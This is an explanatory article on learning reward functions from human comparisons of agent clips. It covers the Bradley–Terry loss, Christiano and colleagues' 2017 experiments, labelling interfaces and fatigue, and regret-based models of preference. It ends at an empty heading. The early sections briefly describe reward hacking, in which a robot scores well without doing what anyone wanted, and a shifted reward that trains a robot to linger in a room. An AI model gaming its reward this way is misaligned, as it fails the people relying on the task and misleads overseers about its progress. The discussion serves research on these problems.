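# Collecting human preferences over agent behaviour to learn reward functions, and the limits of doing so at scale

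## Learning a reward function from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, when nobody has a formula for success. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. After many such choices, a program fits a reward function to them, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent does. A learning algorithm then trains the agent to collect as much of that reward as it can. Much of the literature calls the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, a broader term that also covers ratings and corrections.

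### A robot crossing a room

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Suppose a robot must cross a room and leave by a door six metres away. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the robot's position and speed and the positions of the chairs. Every second the robot takes an *action*, such as a step or a turn. The resulting change from one state to the next is a *transition*, which can depend on chance, since the same step may end in a slip if the floor is wet. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. Following the policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. A short piece of a trajectory is a *segment*, or a *clip* when a person sees it as video.

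The *reward* is a number for each step. Suppose it is the number of metres the robot moved closer to the door during that second, minus five whenever it hits a chair. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, so a clean crossing has a return of 6 and a crossing with one collision has a return of 1. Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, which makes an early arrival worth more. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its illustration. The state is the image on the screen, the actions move the player's figure, and the reward is the score. Somebody has to invent a reward for the robot's room because it has no built-in score like the game's.

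Inventing a reward function is harder than it looks. The formula above doesn't penalise scraping floorboards or frightening children, so a robot trained on it would have no reason to avoid either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A reward for such a task would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to reward hacking, in which the robot scores well without doing what anyone wanted.

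The usual alternative to comparisons is demonstration. In behavioural cloning, the agent learns to copy a person's actions, and in inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. Both need somebody who can do the task. Few people can control a machine with dozens of joints well enough to demonstrate walking, but most can tell a steady gait from a stumble. Zhang and colleagues compare such a person to a sports coach, whose advice helps an athlete even though the coach could not match the athlete's performance. The agent may also become better at the task than the person judging it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which an agent trained with deep TAMER outperformed its human trainers, although deep TAMER learns from a trainer's running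 approval and disapproval rather than from comparisons.

### Behaviour, judgement and training in one loop

A person cannot supply the reward at every step, because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a neural network, called a reward model, on a small number of the person's judgements. The model then supplies rewards for the behaviour the person never sees.

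Their system runs three linked processes. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts. Meanwhile, a person compares pairs of segments from those trajectories and marks one as better, calls the two equally good, or reports being unable to compare them. Supervised learning then refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far, and the policy continues training on the new model's predictions.

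The robot's first policy is close to random, so the first clips might show it toppling over in one and turning on the spot in the other. The labeller prefers the turning. Once the robot walks, the pairs show straighter and more crooked walks, and later they show ways of getting through the room's doorway. Labels from the first hour don't cover doorways, so a reward model fitted only to them would be extrapolating by the time the robot got there. Labellers therefore keep comparing clips throughout training. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering labels only at the start could lead to bizarre behaviour. Because constant refitting keeps changing the reward the policy is trained on, they chose learning algorithms that tolerate such changes.

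The loop is still standard in robotics research. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses it to train a simulated robotic arm, updating the reward model and the policy in turn, but a vision-language model (a network that takes in both images and text) supplies the labels instead of a person. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes an offline variant, in which the agent has only a fixed store of old trajectories and a fixed set of human preferences over pieces of them. The reward model scores every transition in the store, and the policy learns from those scores without interacting further with the environment.

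### From answers to rewards

The labeller gives no numbers, so the fitting step needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. Let S₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip 1, and S₂ the same sum for clip 2. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and serves to rank items from paired comparisons of any kind, turns the two sums into a probability:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

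Dividing through by exp(S₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂))), which depends only on the difference between the sums. The probability is 50% when the sums are equal and approaches 100% as S₁ rises further above S₂. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training then looks for the reward model that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. For one labelled pair, the cross-entropy loss is

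loss = −[μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred)]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, and the reverse if they chose clip 2. Both are one half if the person called it a tie. The system discards pairs that the person could not compare. The total loss is the sum over the remaining pairs, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

Suppose a person compares two clips, each two seconds long. In the first, the robot walks two metres towards the door, and the reward model gives each second a 1, for a sum of 2. In the second, it walks one metre and stops, for a sum of 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person picks the first clip, −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick the second, and 0.81 if they call it a tie. Picking the second clip also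 changes the model more, because the size of the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the sums is then 0.73 rather than 0.27, about 2.7 times as large.

Each label applies to a whole clip, so a single comparison doesn't show which moment determined the preference. The model can learn this only from many comparisons. If people repeatedly prefer clips without a collision to otherwise similar clips with one, the easiest way to reduce the training loss is to predict a low reward at the moment of impact.

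Reward models for language models are trained with the same loss, using two written responses to one prompt in place of the two clips. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

### What comparisons leave open

The formula uses only the difference between two clips' rewards, so no number of comparisons between clips of equal length can separate two reward functions that differ by a constant. For example, adding 1 to the reward for every second in the room raises the two clips' scores from 2 and 1 to 4 and 3, but the predicted preference is still 73%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimate converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. Its error bound also favours pairs that are fairly close in reward. Answers hardly distinguish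 between large gaps, since a gap of 8 and a gap of 10 both predict the same choice more than 99.9% of the time.

The missing constant can do harm only if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. If every episode runs for exactly one minute, the extra 1 per second adds 60 to the return of every policy and doesn't change their ranking. But the room episode ends when the robot reaches the door. A direct crossing takes six seconds and earns 6 under the original reward, while standing still for a minute earns 0. Under the shifted reward, the crossing earns 12 and standing still earns 60, so this reward trains the robot to stay in the room, even though it fits the labels as well as the original does.

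*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) analyses this problem for tasks of variable length and reports catastrophically poor results, with both synthetic and human preferences, when the method does not correct for it. The paper suggests that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often force every episode to the same length. Christiano and colleagues also did this, but their stated reason was that the moment an episode ends can leak information about the task. In principle, comparing clips of unequal length would determine the constant, because it would change the two sums by different amounts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that adding certain segment pairs to the data eased the problem in practice and led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

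The scale of the reward is also arbitrary. Many versions of the formula divide each sum by a temperature, which measures how erratic the labeller's choices are. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. Clips that score 20 and 10 at a temperature of 10 again give 73%. The version above fixes the temperature at 1, so the labeller's consistency sets the unit of reward. A gap of 1 means the labeller picks the higher-scoring clip 73 times in 100, and a more consistent labeller with the same tastes would produce larger numbers. Multiplying all rewards by a positive factor does not change which policy is best, so this freedom is less dangerous than the constant, but it makes the raw output hard to interpret. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of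 zero and a fixed spread before training on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held back from training, and on the behaviour it leads to, because its score is not an absolute measure.

A labeller who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who makes none. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of data could determine if there were an unlimited amount of it. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the labeller's preferences. Suppose a labeller ranks a quick crossing above a slow one and a slow one above a fall, and the robot can take a shortcut that ends half the time in a quick crossing and half the time in a fall. If the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 0, the shortcut is worth 1.5 on average and the slow route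 is better. If they are worth 10, 2 and 0, the ranking is the same, but the shortcut is worth 5 on average and is better than the slow route. Errors that follow the Bradley–Terry pattern reveal how far apart the values are, because the labeller makes fewer errors when the gap is larger.

In that ideal case the comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can happen, including the constant, because the proof allows even a single transition to be compared with an empty clip. The result requires that every pair come up many times and that the errors have exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues think real data are unlikely to meet such assumptions perfectly. Even if the assumptions hold, the comparisons leave the rewards of transitions that cannot occur in the environment completely undetermined.

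### From 2012 to 2017

Researchers were training agents on rankings before they used deep neural networks. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with swarm robotics in mind, where the goal is defined for the whole swarm and an expert can neither write a reward for an individual robot nor show it what to do. The agent demonstrated a policy, the expert ranked it against the best one so far, and the agent updated its model of the expert's preferences before demonstrating another. This linear model described a trajectory by the share of time spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states, and gave each state a weight. On two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses for a cancer patient, the method needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert trajectory. A program ranked the demonstrations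 by a fixed rule in place of a human expert, so the result does not show how well the method copes with human error.

Those rankings covered whole trajectories, and Akrour and colleagues remarked that an expert might like a trajectory only for some fragment of it. In the same year Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked for comparisons between pairs of short runs, often only ten steps long, that began from the same state. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run is closer to what that policy would have done, and they inferred this policy rather than a reward. The expert in their experiments was again a program. On the hill-climbing car problem, 50 queries chosen for their expected effect on the model's posterior did as well as more than 500 random ones, but choosing queries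 carefully helped little on two of the four test problems.

Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from the former work and their form of question from the latter, and applied both to deep reinforcement learning with real people as labellers. They replaced the linear models and hand-coded features with neural networks, and moved from tasks with about four degrees of freedom to tasks with dozens, and to Atari games played from the screen. The two clips in a pair no longer had to start from the same state, which removed the need for a simulator that can be reset at will but made the comparisons harder to interpret. Because the clips were short, the team collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work with less than ten times as much human time.

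Every later refinement still depends on what a person's answer means. Someone who sees only a second or two of behaviour may misread it, or may judge it by what seems likely to happen next. When labellers disagree, a single reward function still has to fit all their answers. Imagined clips add another problem because they come from a learned simulator, which may show transitions that the real environment would never produce.

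## How people are asked to compare clips

A labeller's answer depends on the length of the clips, the wording of the instructions and the buttons offered. Christiano and colleagues published the instructions from their 2017 experiments along with the results, so readers can see what the labels measured and how much work went into them.

### Two clips and four keys

Most of the labellers were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. They watched two clips, each 1.5 seconds long for simulated robots and about 1.7 seconds long for Atari games. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for a tie, and the down key for "can't tell". The program discarded "can't tell" answers and stored each of the others as the two clips and their weights in the loss function, μ₁ and μ₂. The weights are equal for a tie, which trains the reward model to predict similar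 total rewards for the two clips.

Each task came with a description of one or two sentences. For Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker when the clips were close. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright mattered most, followed by speed to the right. In Reacher, a robot arm has to keep its tip close to a target, and staying at a medium distance throughout was better than being near for a while and far for a while. Contractors who labelled Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about.

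Contractors also had to judge only what they saw happen in the clip and ignore how many lives the agent had left or how far into the game it was. A clip that showed the agent dying was bad, but one that began after the death counted as average play. These rules steer people towards comparing the sum of the rewards inside each clip, called the partial return, as the fitting formula assumes they do.

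With instructions this specific, labellers apply someone else's rule. The experiments could therefore test whether quick human judgements convey a known goal to an agent, but they reveal little about what the contractors themselves would have wanted from a robot. Labellers also cannot judge what a video doesn't show. The standard rewards for these robots penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because torque isn't visible in the clips.

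They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen so that the reward model could not use it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, showed its five volunteers the true total reward of each segment above the animations. Volunteers could refer to it when they could not decide, and had to avoid ties where possible. Some of their labels may reflect the displayed number, which makes them weaker evidence about unaided human judgement.

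### What 700 and 5,500 labels achieved

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. To measure what was lost by using human labels, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

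Ant was an exception, because human labels clearly beat simulated ones on that task. People had been told to prefer an upright robot, and this instruction proved to be useful reward shaping, which means giving credit for intermediate achievements that make the final goal easier to reach. The true reward for Ant also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Part of the gain therefore came from the decision to put "standing upright" in the instructions.

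The seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human labels each. Human labels usually worked as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have done worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others labelling the same run, or worked at an uneven pace, which bunched the labels around a narrow range of game situations. Agents trained on simulated labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 labels, but never did so on Space Invaders or Breakout.

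Human labels worked well in the game Enduro and poorly in Qbert. In Enduro, a racing game, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that explores at random seldom manages this, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed A3C, a standard algorithm that learned from the true reward. In Qbert, the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them. An agent trained on simulated labels eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, but an agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, probably because short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. The simulated labeller did not have to interpret the clips because it had the true reward of each one.

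The comparisons between human and simulated labels are rough, because every result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the simulated results are averages of five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari. Also, one of the researchers, rather than a contractor, provided the labels for two of the eight robotics tasks.

The researchers also did all the labelling for three behaviours that had no existing reward function. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught a car to stay level with the traffic, although changes in the background confused it. These behaviours are closer to the method's purpose than the benchmark tasks, since nobody needs human labels to learn a reward that already exists. But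 the labellers knew the system well and had chosen the goals themselves, and the only check on success was to watch the videos.

### How long a clip should be

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation, and with longer ones, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

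A still image of the robot crossing a room with one foot in the air could come from a step or a fall, and a two-second clip shows which. A ten-second clip might show a fall, a recovery and a collision with a chair. This gives the labeller more information, but a single answer has to cover all three events. In the experiments, longer clips were likewise significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame.

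On the robotics tasks, training on single frames instead of clips would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same results. That test used a simulated labeller, which can compare frames without context. Clips probably help human labellers more, and the Qbert result suggests that even 1.7-second clips can be too short.

### Why labels have to keep arriving

In another test, again with simulated labels, agents could behave bizarrely when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

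This outcome makes sense given the early clips. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so its clips would contain many missed balls and hardly any winning shots. A reward model can learn from them that a miss is bad. Once the agent returns every ball, it has nothing left to gain under that model. A few new comparisons between a rally and a winning shot could teach the model to prefer the winning shot.

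Christiano and colleagues did not spread their labels evenly over training, but collected more of them at the start. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. After that, the labelling rate was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames of experience so far. The rate halves by the time the agent has seen two million frames and falls to a third after four million. The schedule is a compromise between having a usable reward model early and correcting it later. Contractors working at their own pace followed it only approximately. On Atari the model also trained on just the latest 3,000 labels, so that a large stock of old answers could not drown out the new ones.

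### The $36 estimate

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. One day of Atari training on a rented machine with a single graphics processor cost about $25. They argued that because the two costs were already similar, reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

The estimate covers only the time spent answering, at a rate of 5,000 labels in five hours, or one every 3.6 seconds without a pause. It leaves out recruitment, the five minutes of practice, the waits when the server ran out of clips, the researchers' time for writing instructions and any failed runs. It is also valid only if anyone can do the labelling. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) point to applications that need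 specialists such as doctors, whose hours cost far more than the minimum wage.

### Comparisons or scores

A labeller could also give each clip a score. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robotics tasks. Their published test of the two formats used a program in place of human labellers. The program supplied each clip's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict either those totals or the comparisons that followed from them. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to fit. On Atari, where the training setup reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. The test therefore supports using comparisons as training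 data, but it cannot show that people find them easier to give than scores.

Later work has not settled whether comparisons are easier to give than ratings. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says comparisons are popular partly because they are assumed to be easier. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which is about choosing the best items from a set rather than robot behaviour, notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give. It says comparisons become more useful once the strongest candidates are known and only their order is in doubt.

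*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tested trajectory ratings from eight people. The raters often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns, which a simulated rater would not do. Even so, agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. Eight people are too few to overturn the usual preference for comparisons over ratings, but the result suggests that ratings don't have to be very consistent to be useful.

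### Sliders, named criteria and marks

A choice between two trajectories doesn't reveal how much better one of them is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for trajectory Q, to 1, a strong preference for trajectory P. They model a person who makes no errors as

slider position = (r(P) − r(Q)) / (α δ), cut off at −1 and 1

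Here r is the person's reward for a trajectory, δ is the largest gap in reward between any two available trajectories, and α is the fraction of δ at which the person pushes the slider all the way. If δ is 10 and α is 0.5, a gap of 2 puts the slider at 0.4, whereas a plain choice would show only which trajectory has the higher reward. Any gap of 5 or more puts the slider at the end.

In a driving simulation, the learned reward weights matched the true ones better after 20 slider answers than after 20 choices. With the best method of picking questions, the match was 0.86 for the slider and 0.77 for choices, where 1 is perfect. Wilde and colleagues then asked 18 people in one study and 14 in another to teach a robot how to serve a drink, with ten questions per method. Models trained on slider answers predicted further slider answers better than models trained on choices. But people found using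 the slider slightly harder than choosing, did not consider it more expressive, and showed no clear preference for the resulting behaviour. The researchers assumed that these users' answers contained random error with a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the simulation. On a scale from −1 to 1, an error of that size makes it hard to tell a mild preference from a fairly strong one.

A single overall answer also mixes different criteria. If one robot is faster and the other is safer, the label depends on which matters more to the person at that moment. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let labellers name criteria in their own words, such as speed or carefulness, and choose a winner on each. Labellers watch whole trajectories, because short segments of a long task may come from different stages and be hard to compare.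 The reward model takes the name of a criterion as an input and gives a separate score for each one. It is trained on the sum of the usual Bradley–Terry losses for all the criteria.

The policy then learns from the separate scores, so users can ask for more speed or more care without retraining it. Across four real and two simulated tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, the method outperformed training on success labels or on overall preferences by 38 percentage points.

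Side-by-side comparison works poorly when every recording is different. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that follows spoken-style instructions and answers questions in a simulated house. Each five-minute session had its own room, conversation and tasks, so the team found the sessions too dissimilar to compare. Giving two sessions the same starting point would not have helped much, since long interactions soon diverge. Raters instead browsed through one recording at a time and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong. They made 5.1 million marks over 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per session.

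The marks are used to compare pairs of moments in the same recording. The later moment counts as better if only positive marks lie between the two, and the earlier moment counts as better if only negative marks do. Training excludes pairs with both kinds of mark between them. A network then learns a value for the recording up to each moment, again with a Bradley–Terry formula, and the agent's reward for a step is the change in that value.

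The agent first learned to imitate people and then trained on this reward. In live sessions it succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the success rate of human players in the same role. For one task, building a tower, Abramson and colleagues also collected new sessions with the improved agent, updated the reward model and trained the agent again. This second round improved the agent further, which supports the earlier finding about fresh labels with feedback from humans.

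Raters marking clips may notice immediate setbacks more easily than long-term benefits. For example, they could give a robot a negative mark for backing away from a door, even if it has to do so to move a chair. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent trained on such marks may avoid a necessary step because raters have often marked it as a mistake.

### Attention and fatigue

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how people compare whole robot runs without a rule to apply. They first had 12 people label 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picks up a can and puts it in a bin. Participants struggled to decide what counted as better. One ranked knocking a can over among the worst faults until he saw the robot pick up a can it had knocked down. Another missed a small collision with the table, and several found the work tedious.

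The team then built an interface that supplements the two videos with links to key moments, such as collisions, and charts of features on which a run is far from average. Early pairs differ widely, so labellers see the range of behaviour before they settle on criteria. Every ten pairs or so, the interface repeats an old pair as a check, then shows encouragement or a suggestion to take a break.

In the main study, 42 people labelled 105 different pairs each, half of them with this interface and half with a plain one. Ten pairs were repeated to measure how often people gave the same answer twice. Average consistency was 0.79 with the plain interface and 0.89 with the new one. Total labelling time rose 39%, from 1,350 to 1,877 seconds. Ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly (3.28 and 3.00 out of 7). Users of the new interface found the work less boring, although many still felt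 there were too many pairs.

Confidence did not differ significantly either, even though people with the plain interface were less consistent. Of the 21 people in that group, 18 ignored power use, 14 ignored contact force, and eight ignored the orientation of the can and gripper. Power use and contact force are invisible on video, like the torques that Christiano and colleagues removed from their rewards.

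Higher consistency does not necessarily mean better labels. People may repeat an answer because the charts drew them to the same feature twice, whether or not that feature matters to them. The reminders alone may also have made people more careful, and the study did not test the parts of the interface separately. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the labels, so it is unknown whether the extra 39% of labelling time would produce a better robot.

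Other designs aim to collect more preferences in the same amount of time. Kompatscher and colleagues arrange all the sampled behaviours in a tree of similar groups, and the user chooses two groups and says which is better. In an evaluation with experts, this produced 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison in the same time. However, each judgement about two groups yields many preferences, so they carry less independent information than the same number of separate answers. In a simulation study on six robotics tasks, the final policies also earned 69% more reward than those trained with pairwise comparison.

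*Improving through Interaction* (2026) asks users to rank three trajectories at a time, which gives three pairwise comparisons. It limits each ranking to three to spare people's working memory. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) collects data while people browse a robot's possible behaviours and try out those that appeal to them. Each trial took 9 seconds on average, compared with 27 seconds to answer a query, but people spent longer in the browsing interface overall.

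The most severe fatigue appears in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which is about assistive robots for people with paralysis. Participants who compared pairs of robot configurations on video completed about 41 comparisons before a 30-minute limit stopped them.

| Study | What people judged | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds, with a stated rule | 3–5 seconds |
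| Lyu and colleagues, plain interface | Whole runs of up to 8 seconds | About 12 seconds |
| Lyu and colleagues, new interface | The same runs, with charts and key moments | About 16 seconds |
| *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* | Queries about robot behaviours | 27 seconds |
| *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* | Videos of an assistive robot from two viewpoints | About 44 seconds |

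The table shows how far the 2017 time estimate depends on very short clips and simple rules, although the tasks differ too much to isolate the effect of clip length. At 44 seconds each, 5,000 answers would take 61 hours instead of five. Studies of whole robot behaviours usually collect far fewer answers. Wilde and colleagues used ten questions per method, and *CRED* (2026), which also limited the number of conditions to avoid tiring its participants, used six per task. Such small numbers can be enough when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features the researchers chose in advance.

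## What a preference between cut-off clips reveals

Most clips end before the consequences of the behaviour appear. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car travelling fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward in the second clip, while nothing bad has happened yet in the first. A program that only adds up the rewards inside each clip therefore predicts that people will choose the car that is about to crash.

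Most viewers would probably choose the other car, because they can tell what is about to happen. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what happened inside the clip, but people may find it hard to ignore what they expect to happen next. If they can't, the program has to interpret their answers differently.

### Three accounts of one answer

Partial return, regret and bootstrapped return are three ways of scoring a clip. The scores go into the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two clips into a probability. For a clip of T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T, the scores are

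partial return = r₁ + … + r_T

regret = V\*(start) − (r₁ + … + r_T + V\*(end))

bootstrapped return = r₁ + … + r_T + V(end)

V\*(start) and V\*(end) are the highest returns an agent could collect from the clip's first and last states onwards. Regret is the return lost through the behaviour in the clip, and Knox and colleagues' model predicts that people choose the clip with less regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) developed the third account, in which V(end) is the return the viewer expects after the clip, and the viewer may be wrong about it.

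Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step, and two clips both start 10 steps from the door. In the first clip the robot takes 3 steps towards the door, and in the second it takes 3 steps away. Both partial returns are −3, so the partial return model predicts that the viewer is equally likely to choose either clip. But the first robot ends 7 steps from the door and the second ends 13 steps away. The first clip's regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0, and the second clip's is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. With this difference of 6, the regret model predicts that the viewer chooses the first clip with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶), or about 99.8%. If the viewer expects both robots to take the shortest route from then on, the bootstrapped returns are −10 and −16, which give the same prediction.

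Regret and bootstrapped return can disagree when the clips start in different places. If the second robot instead starts 5 steps from the door and steps forwards, backwards and forwards again, it ends 4 steps away. It has taken 3 steps to get 1 step closer, so its regret is 2. Its bootstrapped return is −7, which is better than the first robot's −10 because the second robot started closer. The regret model gives the first robot an 88% chance of being chosen, and the bootstrapped return model gives the second robot a 95% chance. Viewers judge how well the robot acted under the regret model and how well things turned out for it under the bootstrapped return model.

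The formula for regret above applies only when actions have predictable results. When chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues compare each action's expected return, Q\*, with that of the best action:

regret = the sum over steps of [V\*(state) − Q\*(state, action)]

In one example from Knox and colleagues, the agent can play safe and earn 0, or gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better decision. A clip of a lost gamble therefore has a regret of 0, and a clip of playing safe has a regret of 0.5. The regret model predicts that 62% of viewers prefer the lost gamble, whereas the partial return model predicts that almost nobody does. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, and that training or the interface influences which one they judge.

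Knox and colleagues prove that if people did judge by regret, and gave unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, any reward function that reproduced their answers would have the same best policies as the original. Clips with zero regret rank highest and contain exactly the best actions, so any reward function that gives the same ranking must agree on which actions are best. The proof holds even if the labeller never makes a mistake, whereas partial-return labels show how far apart the values are only if the labeller makes mistakes of the right form. Regret also determines the constant that partial return leaves open, because adding a bonus large enough to make staying in a room better than leaving it changes each clip's regret and therefore the predicted answers.

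### Fifty people and a delivery van

The proof assumes that labels follow regret. Knox and colleagues built a simple delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid to test whether people's answers do. A van moves one cell at a time. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and both end the episode. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road or 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Bad driving is easy to spot, but the best route is hard to work out from most positions. This puts the regret model at some disadvantage, because it assumes that viewers can recognise the best behaviour.

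The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts and drove the van on practice maps, each designed to teach one or two rules, and then on the map used for the comparisons. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers removed 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a test of the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs.

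To compare the models, Knox and colleagues gave each one the true rewards, fitted only their overall scale, and measured its loss on answers not used in the fitting. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. These losses correspond to the models giving the recorded answers a typical probability of 54% and 57%, although ties lower both figures because no prediction can score better than 0.69 on a tie. The regret model predicted people's answers better, but it still left much of their behaviour unexplained.

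The data also contain more direct evidence that people looked ahead. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. Marklund and Van Roy see similar evidence in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, where the learned reward reflected rewards that had not yet arrived.

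Knox and colleagues then split the answers into equal parts, learned a reward function from each, and trained a policy on it. They called a policy near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. With roughly 18 to 90 answers per part, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, and the regret model's average return was only slightly higher. On this map, extra labels could therefore make up for most of the harm from using the wrong model.

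How the researchers chose the pairs affects this comparison. In the first round, they included many pairs on which the two models disagree. Trained on that round alone, the partial return model always produced policies worse than random driving, so they collected 375 more answers specifically to help it. The near-tie on large datasets depends on those additions. The study also discarded 65% of its participants, which affects the comparison because people who don't understand a task may follow neither model.

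The regret model is also harder to use, because the best achievable return from every state changes each time the program changes the reward function. Knox and colleagues avoided recomputing it by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording how often each would meet coins, sheep, brick and so on. The return of each policy under any new reward is then a weighted sum of those counts, and the best policy in the set gives an approximate V\*. This is practical for a reward with six weights, but a robot that learns from camera images would need a different method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method that starts from the regret model and learns a policy from the answers without a separate reward function.

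### When the program assumes the wrong account

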